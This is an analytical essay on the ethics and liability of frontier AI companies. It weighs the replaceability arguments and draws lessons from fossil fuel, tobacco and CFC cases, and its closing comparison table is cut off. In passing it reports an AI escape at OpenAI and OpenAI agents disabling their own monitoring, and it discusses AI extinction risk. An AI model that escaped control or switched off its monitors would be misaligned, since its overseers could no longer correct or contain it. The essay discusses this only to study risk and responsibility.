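The law already punishes some people for creating danger even when it harms no one. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still committed a crime. If a second driver, equally drunk, kills a child on the same road, the difference between them is luck. Most people think both drivers deserve some blame, but they disagree about whether the second deserves more.

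In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, the stakes were far greater, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and nobody had asked the people at risk whether they accepted it.

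Häggström thinks all these differences make the release harder to justify. But higher stakes can also help justify taking a risk. A passenger on the way to hospital with a heart attack might accept the jump, and advanced AI might save many lives. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. Humanity's survival is only weak evidence that the decision was right, because a release with a 1% chance of disaster would also go well 99 times out of 100.

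Some level of risk must be low enough to accept. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. But even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, since philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

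The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for AI. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns companies not to apply such a number to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The total risk would be lower if the individual risks depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether current safety methods work at all, because each safe release would then be evidence that later ones were safer.

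### Consent and ordinary technology

Almost nobody has agreed to the risk that AI companies may be creating. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, but Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't transfer well to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop a railway, and most of the progress that made people richer would have been impossible.

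Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be much better than nothing, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfect American election would leave most of the people at risk without a say.

A defender of the companies might reply that every useful technology imposes risks without consent. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, many of them pedestrians who never agreed to the danger, and few people conclude that selling cars is wrong. One answer is the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's 2003 argument that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but most people also benefit from roads.

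McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, likewise distinguishes dangers that could end humanity from everyday risks that people impose on each other. Society can also learn from car crashes, as engineers did when they added seat belts, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. This reply is weaker for lesser catastrophes. An AI disaster that killed a million people would be terrible, but the survivors could change the rules afterwards, as they do with cars.

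Whether AI is a fair system in Hansson's sense depends on who gets the benefits. A farmer without internet access faces the same extinction risk as an AI company's shareholders but has much less to gain from a rising share price. Amodei (2026) predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Cheap new medicines would narrow the gap if they reached the farmer.

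According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic recently gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the gift is worth about $6 for each person on Earth. That is generous for a company but a small payment for a risk of death that its chief executive has put at 10% or more.

### Recklessness and postericide

A person acts recklessly by knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason. McKinnon would make the worst cases an international crime called postericide, which covers "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". A person could commit it by creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued, even if they had not killed anyone.

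Recklessness is essential here because hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide that covers only the intentional destruction of humanity, and no AI company seems to intend that. The crime McKinnon proposes covers recklessness, so it could apply to people who would be horrified by the result. In one of her examples, a fossil fuel company cools the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Decades later a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and temperatures soar.

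McKinnon says that only large organisations are likely to be able to do such things, but international courts try individuals. Prosecutors would therefore have to link particular executives or officials to what their organisation did. They would not need an exact probability of extinction. McKinnon borrows three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which we should act on a danger even if nobody can say how likely it is:

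| Shue's condition | How well AI fits |
|---|---|
| The possible loss is massive | Clearly, if the loss is human extinction |
| People understand well how the loss would happen, and the conditions for it are building up | Only partly, because experts still disagree about how AI could cause extinction |
| Prevention would not cost too much | A slowdown fits better than a ban, which would delay more of the benefits |

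McKinnon doesn't accuse any real company, and in 2017 she placed AI among the dangers we understand much less well than climate change. The evidence has grown since then, notably with the July 2026 escape at OpenAI. But Amodei took the escape as a warning about agents taking over the internet, and a case for postericide would need to show more clearly how that could lead to near extinction.

AI companies know about the danger, so a charge of recklessness depends on whether they have a good enough reason to accept it, though courts use several more specific tests of fault. The reason they give most often is that the danger would exist even without them.

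### The replaceability argument

The simplest version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If this company stopped, others would build equally dangerous AI at about the same time.
2. The company's departure would therefore not reduce the total risk.
3. Taking part in something risky is wrong only if it increases the total risk.
4. So the company does nothing wrong by taking part.

Several founders have suggested that AI would be developed with or without them. Sam Altman remarked in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing, whether deliberately or not, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

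A stronger version, the safer-developer argument, replaces the first premise with the claim that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would take its place and make the world more dangerous. On this version, the company is innocent and may even have a duty to stay.

Anthropic used this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy when it dropped its promise to pause alone. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic admitted in the policy that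 the situation it described had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of something it expected to happen.

The "Race to the Top" is another form of the safer-developer argument, in which a careful company at the frontier improves its rivals by setting an example. Amodei denies that the race means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build AI first is a reason to have some developers in democratic countries, but it doesn't justify any particular company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of their Chinese rivals. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do, which makes an agreement between the two countries more plausible.

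### What happens when one company leaves

Suppose company A is as likely as all its rivals combined to be first to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 4% if A builds it first and 8% if a rival does, so the overall risk is 6%. If A leaves the race and a rival still builds the AI, the risk rises to 8%.

| What happens next | Calculation | Total risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
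| Rivals feel less pressure and take more care, which cuts their risk to 5% | 100% × 5% | 5% | Down 1 point |
| A's staff start a new company with the same safety practices | 50% × 4% + 50% × 8% | 6% | None |
| Rivals carry on exactly as before | 100% × 8% | 8% | Up 2 points |
| A reckless newcomer, with a 12% risk, takes A's place | 50% × 12% + 50% × 8% | 10% | Up 4 points |

Company A is twice as safe as its rivals, yet in the first row the world becomes safer when it leaves. This requires the rivals' risk to fall by more than a quarter, from 8% to below 6%. In the simple race model, going from three equally careful companies to two cuts the risk by exactly a quarter, while going from five to four cuts it by only about 6%. The replaceability argument is therefore stronger when there are many companies, unless the one that leaves was setting the pace for the others.

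A company that replaced Anthropic might not be much less careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade for existential safety and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests. If Anthropic's customers and chips went to OpenAI, the difference in care might be small. If they went to xAI, which received an F overall, the difference could be much larger.

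### Does it matter that someone else would do it?

We blame a thief who steals an unlocked bicycle even if another thief would have stolen it anyway. Examples like this count against the third premise of the replaceability argument, because they suggest that an action can be wrong even if it makes no difference to the outcome.

The NESS test supports the same conclusion when several companies contribute at once. Suppose any two of three companies are enough to keep up a race that ends in disaster. No single company could have prevented the disaster by leaving, but each was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to cause it, so all three contributed. The test shows only that they contributed, not that they were at fault. A power station that supplied essential electricity would also count as a contributor, though nobody would blame it much.

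In his 1975 article "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 hungry bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl. By the next raid, the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody can notice that fraction by itself.

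Glover's example of the bandits and the beans is a good answer to a company that says its share of the risk is too small to matter. It is a weaker answer to a company that says somebody else would take its place, because a bandit who stayed away would leave 100 beans behind, while a company that was replaced might not reduce the risk at all. Glover emphasised side effects in cases of replacement. A refusal can encourage others to refuse, and each person who gives in makes it easier for the next to do the same. If a leading AI company closed because it thought its work too dangerous, governments would probably take the danger more seriously.

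Bernard Williams, another philosopher, described a case in 1973 that is closer to the safer-developer argument. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who cares only about results would tell George to accept, since the weapons would be developed more slowly.

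Unlike George, an AI company has to work quickly to stay at the frontier, which speeds up its rivals too. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. If he is right, a company that causes dangerous models to arrive a year sooner may do great harm, however careful it is.

Amodei's partial answer is that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, speeding up development then did less harm than speeding it up now would. But competition also draws in money, chips and staff that speed up later development, so the two periods are hard to separate.

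Mowshowitz reproduces a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin of things Anthropic had done that seem to conflict with its caution. The list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and agreed that some other items, including the comment, could have been handled better. He responded with his own list of Anthropic's actions, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, support for California's safety law, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

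Amodei argued that these choices cost Anthropic a great deal, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. But the cost of a choice to a company is a poor measure of how much safer it makes the world. A company could spend heavily on a safeguard that blocks very few attacks, or help every developer by publishing a safety method at little expense. Neither list shows whether Anthropic has reduced the risk more than it has increased it.

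### The bias of judging one's own necessity

A company has a strong interest in concluding that the world needs it. Karpf accepts, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still doubts that the industry should police itself. Sincere people also tend to overrate their own judgement, and a founder who decides that the company is doing harm has to give up a life's work and a fortune.

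The industry's history gives more reason for doubt. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence to benefit everyone. According to Häggström, distrust of DeepMind helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI later helped produce Anthropic and xAI. Each founder could believe they were making AI safer, but the result was four companies instead of one. xAI now has much lower safety grades than OpenAI.

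These companies could not all have been the safest developer, but several could still have been safer than whoever would have replaced them, so the history doesn't refute the argument for every company. It does show that a founder's confidence is unreliable evidence that their company is safer.

Even unselfish founders would make this mistake too often. Suppose that one more frontier company would increase the total risk, and five well-meaning groups each consider whether to start one. If each group has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that its company would help, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. When any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member tends to decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and suggest that people in this position give weight to the judgement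 of those who decided not to act.

### What evidence would decide the question?

The best evidence would be what rivals do after a careful company changes its behaviour. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and by 2025 eleven other companies had one. This supports Amodei's view, though governments were also pressing companies to write frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's 2026 changes will probably spread too. It says it would be good if other companies copied the new risk reports, but warns that they might use the changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

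Standards on military work have moved in the other direction. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether military AI makes a catastrophe more likely. Still, if careful companies reliably raised the standards of others, we might expect at least one of these bans to have survived.

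Anthropic's six-week training delay is a useful test of the replaceability argument, the claim that others would do the same thing anyway. If OpenAI and Google use the time to get ahead, the claim becomes more believable. If they slow down as well, Anthropic has more influence over the total risk than the claim allows. That second result would be awkward for the safer-developer argument, which depends on Anthropic strongly influencing its rivals' safety but only weakly influencing their speed. Both could be true, but a company that relies on this argument would need to show that they are.

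It would also help to know where a departing company's resources would go, which outside evaluators could estimate if they had access to contracts and staff surveys. Rivals could buy its chips within weeks, but some of its researchers might leave the field or work for a government. A company that really believes the safer-developer argument could also name in advance the evidence that would make it leave. Amodei's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely is not enough, because a company should also leave if safe AI is possible and its presence makes that outcome less likely.

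Until such evidence exists, the argument is a stronger defence against the charge of adding to the risk than against blame. If a company is replaceable, it may not be a catastrophic risk actor. It could still be at fault for carelessness, for misleading the public, or for opposing rules that would make everyone stop together, because no rival forces it to do any of these.

### The responsibility of staff and investors

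Staff can make the same excuse as their employer, since another engineer would usually be willing to take the job. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make individually. His example was the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the result, but each crew still took part in destroying the city.

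An engineer who trains frontier models clearly takes part in building them. Someone who serves lunch at the same office may help the company just as reliably but hardly shares its goal. Safety researchers are harder to classify because they join the project to make it less dangerous, and if they all left, it would probably continue with fewer precautions. On Kutz's view they are still accountable as participants, but if the company is really making the world safer, they may have no reason to regret taking part.

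List distinguishes between people who carry out a group's decisions, people who authorise them, and people who design the organisation. At an AI company, these are mainly the managers, the directors and owners, and the founders. A founder who gave the board no power to stop a release could share responsibility for a disaster long after leaving.

Some employees have decided they could no longer take part. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and said that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned in September (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

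Others have stayed and asked for change. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that more than 1,000 AI workers, including Amodei and Kaplan, backed an international effort to find ways to slow frontier development. People who sign a statement and stay still contribute to the work. Staying may be the better choice for someone who can still change what the company does, but a researcher who stays for that reason should be able to name something they have changed.

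Investors are further from the work, and their responsibility varies more. People who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering gave the company money after it had warned them of the danger in its prospectus. Someone who later buys those shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly, though strong demand for the shares makes it easier for the company to raise more money. A worker whose pension fund tracks the whole stock market may not know that they own any. On Kutz's account, this worker barely takes part, while the fund's managers know what they hold and can question the company's directors.

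## What do cases from fossil fuels, tobacco and chemicals show?

Oil, tobacco and chemical companies faced accusations of endangering the public long before AI companies did, and decades of research and litigation have produced much better evidence about them than exists about AI companies. Carbon emissions are a good test of causal contribution because scientists can measure them in tonnes. ExxonMobil's files show how much a company can know about a danger, and the tobacco industry's campaign shows how companies can hide one. The chemical company DuPont eventually agreed to stop making a product that was destroying the ozone layer.

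### Tracing carbon to its producers

Most studies of responsibility for climate change used to count emissions by country. Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, counted them by producer, using production records from as far back as 1854. Ninety producers passed a threshold of 8 million tonnes of carbon a year: 50 investor-owned companies, 31 state-owned companies and nine current or former centrally planned states. Heede's *Supplementary materials* (2013) describe the threshold as a practical choice that kept the list manageable but left out thousands of smaller firms.

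Heede estimated emissions from oil production by first subtracting the roughly 8% of oil that goes into products such as lubricants and road oil, which mostly keep their carbon. The rest releases about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel when burned, so a company that pumped a billion barrels would account for about 370 million tonnes. Heede then added emissions from the gas that producers flare, leak or use to run their own operations. Carbon Majors, the database that grew out of this work, leaves out fuel that a company buys from another producer to avoid counting the same barrel twice.

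The 90 producers' emissions totalled the equivalent of 914 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 63% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751. Half of that was emitted in 1986 or later. When one company bought another, Heede added the acquired company's past emissions to the buyer's total. A high total can therefore reflect old mergers as well as decisions by the company's own managers.

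InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces 34.7 billion tonnes of emissions in 2024 to 166 active producers. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies accounted for over half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide that year, down from 36 in 2023. Governments fully or mostly owned the ten largest emitters. Investor-owned companies produced less than a quarter of the total.

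Yet Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* points out that most legal action has targeted Western oil companies. These companies have large historical emissions, but they are also easier to sue than Saudi Aramco or Coal India. The same could happen with AI, since Anthropic is much easier to sue in a California court than DeepSeek.

### From emissions to damage

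A tonne of carbon dioxide is not yet an injury. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much money the world lost because of each company's emissions. They compared the real world with one in which a single company's emissions had never happened, in three steps:

1. **Global temperature.** They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times, with and without the company's emissions. Chevron turned out to be responsible for about 0.025°C of the warming of more than 1°C by 2020.
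2. **Local heat.** They used 80 simulations from larger models to estimate how much hotter this made the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. **Economic loss.** They used past data on heat and economic growth to put a price on those hotter days. Tropical regions lose more than 1 percentage point of growth for each extra degree, while temperate regions lose little. The estimate allows for economies recovering within two or three years.

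The study attributes a total of $28 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 to the 111 producers it covers, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The table combines the study's results for four companies with InfluenceMap's emissions data.

| Company | Share of fossil and cement CO₂ since 1750 | Share in 2024 | Heat losses, 1991–2020 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 3.7% | 4.3% | $2.05 trillion (0.85–3.64) |
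| Gazprom | 2.3% | 2.8% | $2.00 trillion (0.83–3.55) |
| Chevron | 3.1% | 1.3% | $1.98 trillion (0.79–3.57) |
| ExxonMobil | 2.8% | 1.6% | $1.91 trillion (0.77–3.43) |

Callahan and Mankin conclude that "the scientific case for climate liability is closed". This conclusion is easier to accept for losses over 30 years than for a single event. Their estimate for Chevron's effect on the 2010 Russian heatwave ranges from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

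The comparison also assumes that nobody else would have sold the oil that Chevron didn't. But other producers would probably have sold some of it. If they had replaced 80% of Chevron's oil, closing Chevron would have prevented losses of about $400 billion rather than $2 trillion. The study shows that Chevron's emissions did harm, but not how much of that harm other producers would have caused if Chevron had closed.

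Proportional liability avoids the problem by dividing the damage according to each company's emissions. Suppose global warming triples the chance of a flood. Warming then accounts for two-thirds of the risk, so a company with 3% of all emissions would owe 2% of the damage, whether or not the flood would have happened without that company's emissions. Callahan and Mankin warn that courts may be reluctant to accept this method, and that a company's share of emissions may differ from its share of a particular injury.

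The result also depends on when the count begins. Choosing that date requires a judgment about when a company should have known better, which climate models can't provide. For a company with 5% of global emissions, the losses are $4.2 trillion counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus.

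Few climate lawsuits had succeeded by May 2025, and none had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). That month a German court dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE over melting glaciers. According to InfluenceMap, the court still accepted that a company could, in principle, be liable for climate harm.

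### Should producers or users count?

Nearly 90% of the emissions in the Carbon Majors database come from customers burning the fuel. An oil company can therefore say that it only sold what drivers, airlines and power stations wanted to buy. Customers got transport and electricity, and Callahan and Mankin didn't subtract those benefits from their estimate of the damage.

Heede argues for counting producers anyway because they grew rich from selling the fuel, many have the money and engineering skill to help, and they own reserves that will cause much more warming if anyone burns them. Callahan and Mankin add that customers have already paid the companies for the benefits. They compare the companies to a drug maker, which must warn about side effects even if its medicine works. The people who lost most from extreme heat also tend to live in poor countries that benefited least from fossil fuels.

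Blame also depends on what each party knew and what else it could have done. A commuter in 1985 who lived far from a bus route had few alternatives to driving, while Exxon had more choice and knew much more about climate change. Drivers and governments know far more today, so they bear more of the responsibility than they did then.

AI companies often keep more control over their product than oil companies do. An oil company cannot stop a customer from burning oil it has sold, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, refuse a request or shut the model down. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the oil company, because it cannot take them back. *Las emisiones pasadas de los 178 mayores productores de petróleo* (Villellas, 2026) reports that past emissions from 178 producers will still be adding between 0.31°C and 0.45°C to global temperatures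 in 2500.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists knew

In 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned managers about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate the warnings were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. ExxonMobil's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

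Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming observed up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched the observed rate within the margin of error. A good climate model can still give a wrong forecast if emissions rise faster or slower than its users expected, so the researchers also compared the warming with the heating effect of the gases in the air. Twelve of the 16 passed this test. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test and how related projections are counted.

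They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the no-warming forecast)

If temperatures rose by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.25°C would be off by 0.05°C and the no-warming forecast by 0.20°C, so the projection's skill score would be 75%. ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72% for temperature over time. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

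ExxonMobil's public statements were very different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the company lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". By then, its scientists had been reporting such predictions for 23 years. Supran and colleagues found that the company also exaggerated uncertainties and disparaged climate models.

Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in some lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral. The high scores also came decades later, so an executive in 1982 could not have known how accurate the projections would prove. Not all the research was secret, since five of the 12 documents that contained projections were published scientific papers. The case against ExxonMobil is that it told the public the science was too weak to act on while its own scientists were producing good forecasts.

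Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025) quotes Mankin saying the link between emissions and damage is "only part of the equation". He thinks lawsuits are much stronger when they combine evidence of harm with evidence that the companies knew about it and hid it.

### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. John Hill, whose public relations firm they hired, persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the aim as sowing doubt.

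The companies also agreed not to compete on safety. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) quotes a planning memo under which no company would suggest that its cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. From then on, they insisted for more than 40 years that the link between smoking and cancer was an open question.

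The companies' new Tobacco Industry Research Committee gave out research grants, but much of the work had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes a 1963 document in which the law firm Covington & Burling called most of the research "diffuse" and said it was not designed to test the case against cigarettes. Even sound studies could serve the campaign, because they let the companies say that research was continuing.

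Tobacco company staff privately accepted that smoking caused disease. By the early 1970s the companies also knew that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier, because smokers inhaled more deeply or smoked more of them to get the same nicotine. They continued to sell these brands as a reassuring choice for people worried about their health.

The US government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine, low-tar cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to young people, and had suppressed evidence. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

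The government did not win on everything. Kessler found no proof that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less dangerous cigarettes. During the trial, the appeal court ruled that the government could not use the racketeering law to make the companies hand over past profits. In 2015 it decided that the companies did not have to announce that they had deliberately deceived the public, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015). The law allowed only orders that prevented future fraud, and the announcement concerned past conduct.

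Liggett broke away from the other companies. It admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, restricted its advertising and helped the government with its claims. Kessler decided that Liggett was unlikely to commit fraud again and imposed no injunction on it. A company's later conduct can therefore change how a court treats it, even when it took part in the original wrongdoing.

Tobacco companies also supported voluntary agreements to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a major UK-based company, which showed that tobacco companies knew these agreements did not work. In Britain, children still saw a lot of tobacco marketing after the industry had agreed to restrict it.

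### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. That layer protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the theory unproven but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs threatened health.

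The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes, then cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The alternatives cost more, so customers had no reason to switch. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the following year DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont supported the treaty but still refused to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere too. Within two weeks, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

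Giving up CFCs cost DuPont relatively little. They brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of its sales, and DuPont was in a good position to sell the substitutes, which would fetch higher prices. Because the treaty restricted production and trade with countries outside it, a less careful rival could not simply take over DuPont's customers.

Some historians therefore think the decision owed more to commercial interest than to conscience. The timing supports both explanations. DuPont backed global limits when it had reason to fear that the United States might act alone and put American producers at a disadvantage. But it gave up CFCs entirely only after the new evidence appeared, keeping a promise it had made 14 years earlier.

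DuPont behaved very differently over PFOA, a PFAS chemical it used to make Teflon. In 2005 it agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had accused it of failing to report what it knew about the chemical's risks. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits over contaminated water near a plant in West Virginia. This record makes it hard to attribute the ozone decision to DuPont's character. Circumstances, especially a treaty that bound its rivals, probably mattered more.

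The ozone layer is now recovering, although the Antarctic hole will probably take until the 2060s to close. Some of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

### Beck's organised irresponsibility

The sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that modern societies increasingly created dangers for which nobody had to answer. He developed the idea in *Risk Society* (1986) and two years later called it "organised irresponsibility". In his view, rules about blame still assume a factory accident in which one owner's boiler explodes and injures the workers beside it. But if pollution from thousands of chimneys kills a forest, no one can show which chimney killed which tree, and every factory may have obeyed the law.

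One of Beck's examples was a German glass factory that went on trial in the 1980s after dust containing lead and arsenic fell on the nearby town. Nobody seriously disputed where the dust came from. But three other glass factories in the area gave off the same pollutants, which counted in the owners' favour, and the owners received only a small fine. Beck observed that such rules make each polluter less liable as the number of polluters grows.

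Beck also emphasised the burden of proof. Uncertainty about a product's safety protects the company if victims must prove that the product is dangerous, but keeps the product off the market if the company must prove that it is safe. The tobacco companies understood that, because they never had to prove that cigarettes were safe, they only had to keep the question open.

Beck's suggested test is whether private insurers would cover an industry's worst accidents. Nuclear power fails this test, and many governments limit what its operators must pay. Frontier AI might fail too, since Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. But insurers also turn down new products because they lack data, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the industry is dangerous.

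Callahan and Mankin's work suggests that Beck was too pessimistic about some kinds of harm. Scientists can now at least estimate the link between one company's emissions and losses in one region, which they once thought impossible. But getting there took them about 20 years, and most of the emissions had happened by then.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents even if everyone is careful. The parts of these technologies interact in ways nobody fully anticipates, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

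Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each failure was fairly ordinary, but the operators could not understand the combination in time.

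Complexity is dangerous partly because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, while one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of interacting disastrously in a given year, the smaller system would have about a 0.5% chance of disaster and the larger one about 39%. Real parts don't all interact, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Adding an alarm or backup can also make a system less safe, because the new part can interact with the others.

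A group of researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Perrow's supporters replied that such organisations learn from frequent practice and small mistakes, which is much harder when the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

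AI agents fit Perrow's description fairly well. They act quickly, work with tools their developers did not build, and can interfere with safety equipment, as OpenAI's agents did when they disabled their own monitoring. But developers can loosen the coupling. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, which gives people time to notice a problem before it spreads.

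Perrow's theory doesn't excuse the companies. He thought most accidents, including the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, came from ordinary negligence. If a system is bound to fail eventually, the people who chose to build it are responsible for that choice, even if no operator was at fault. Perrow recommended giving up the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear power.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

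| | Fossil fuels | Tobacco | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured harm** | About $834 billion in heat losses per 1% of emissions | Cancer risk rises with the number of cigarettes | Scientists can estimate ozone loss per tonne | No agreed unit of danger |
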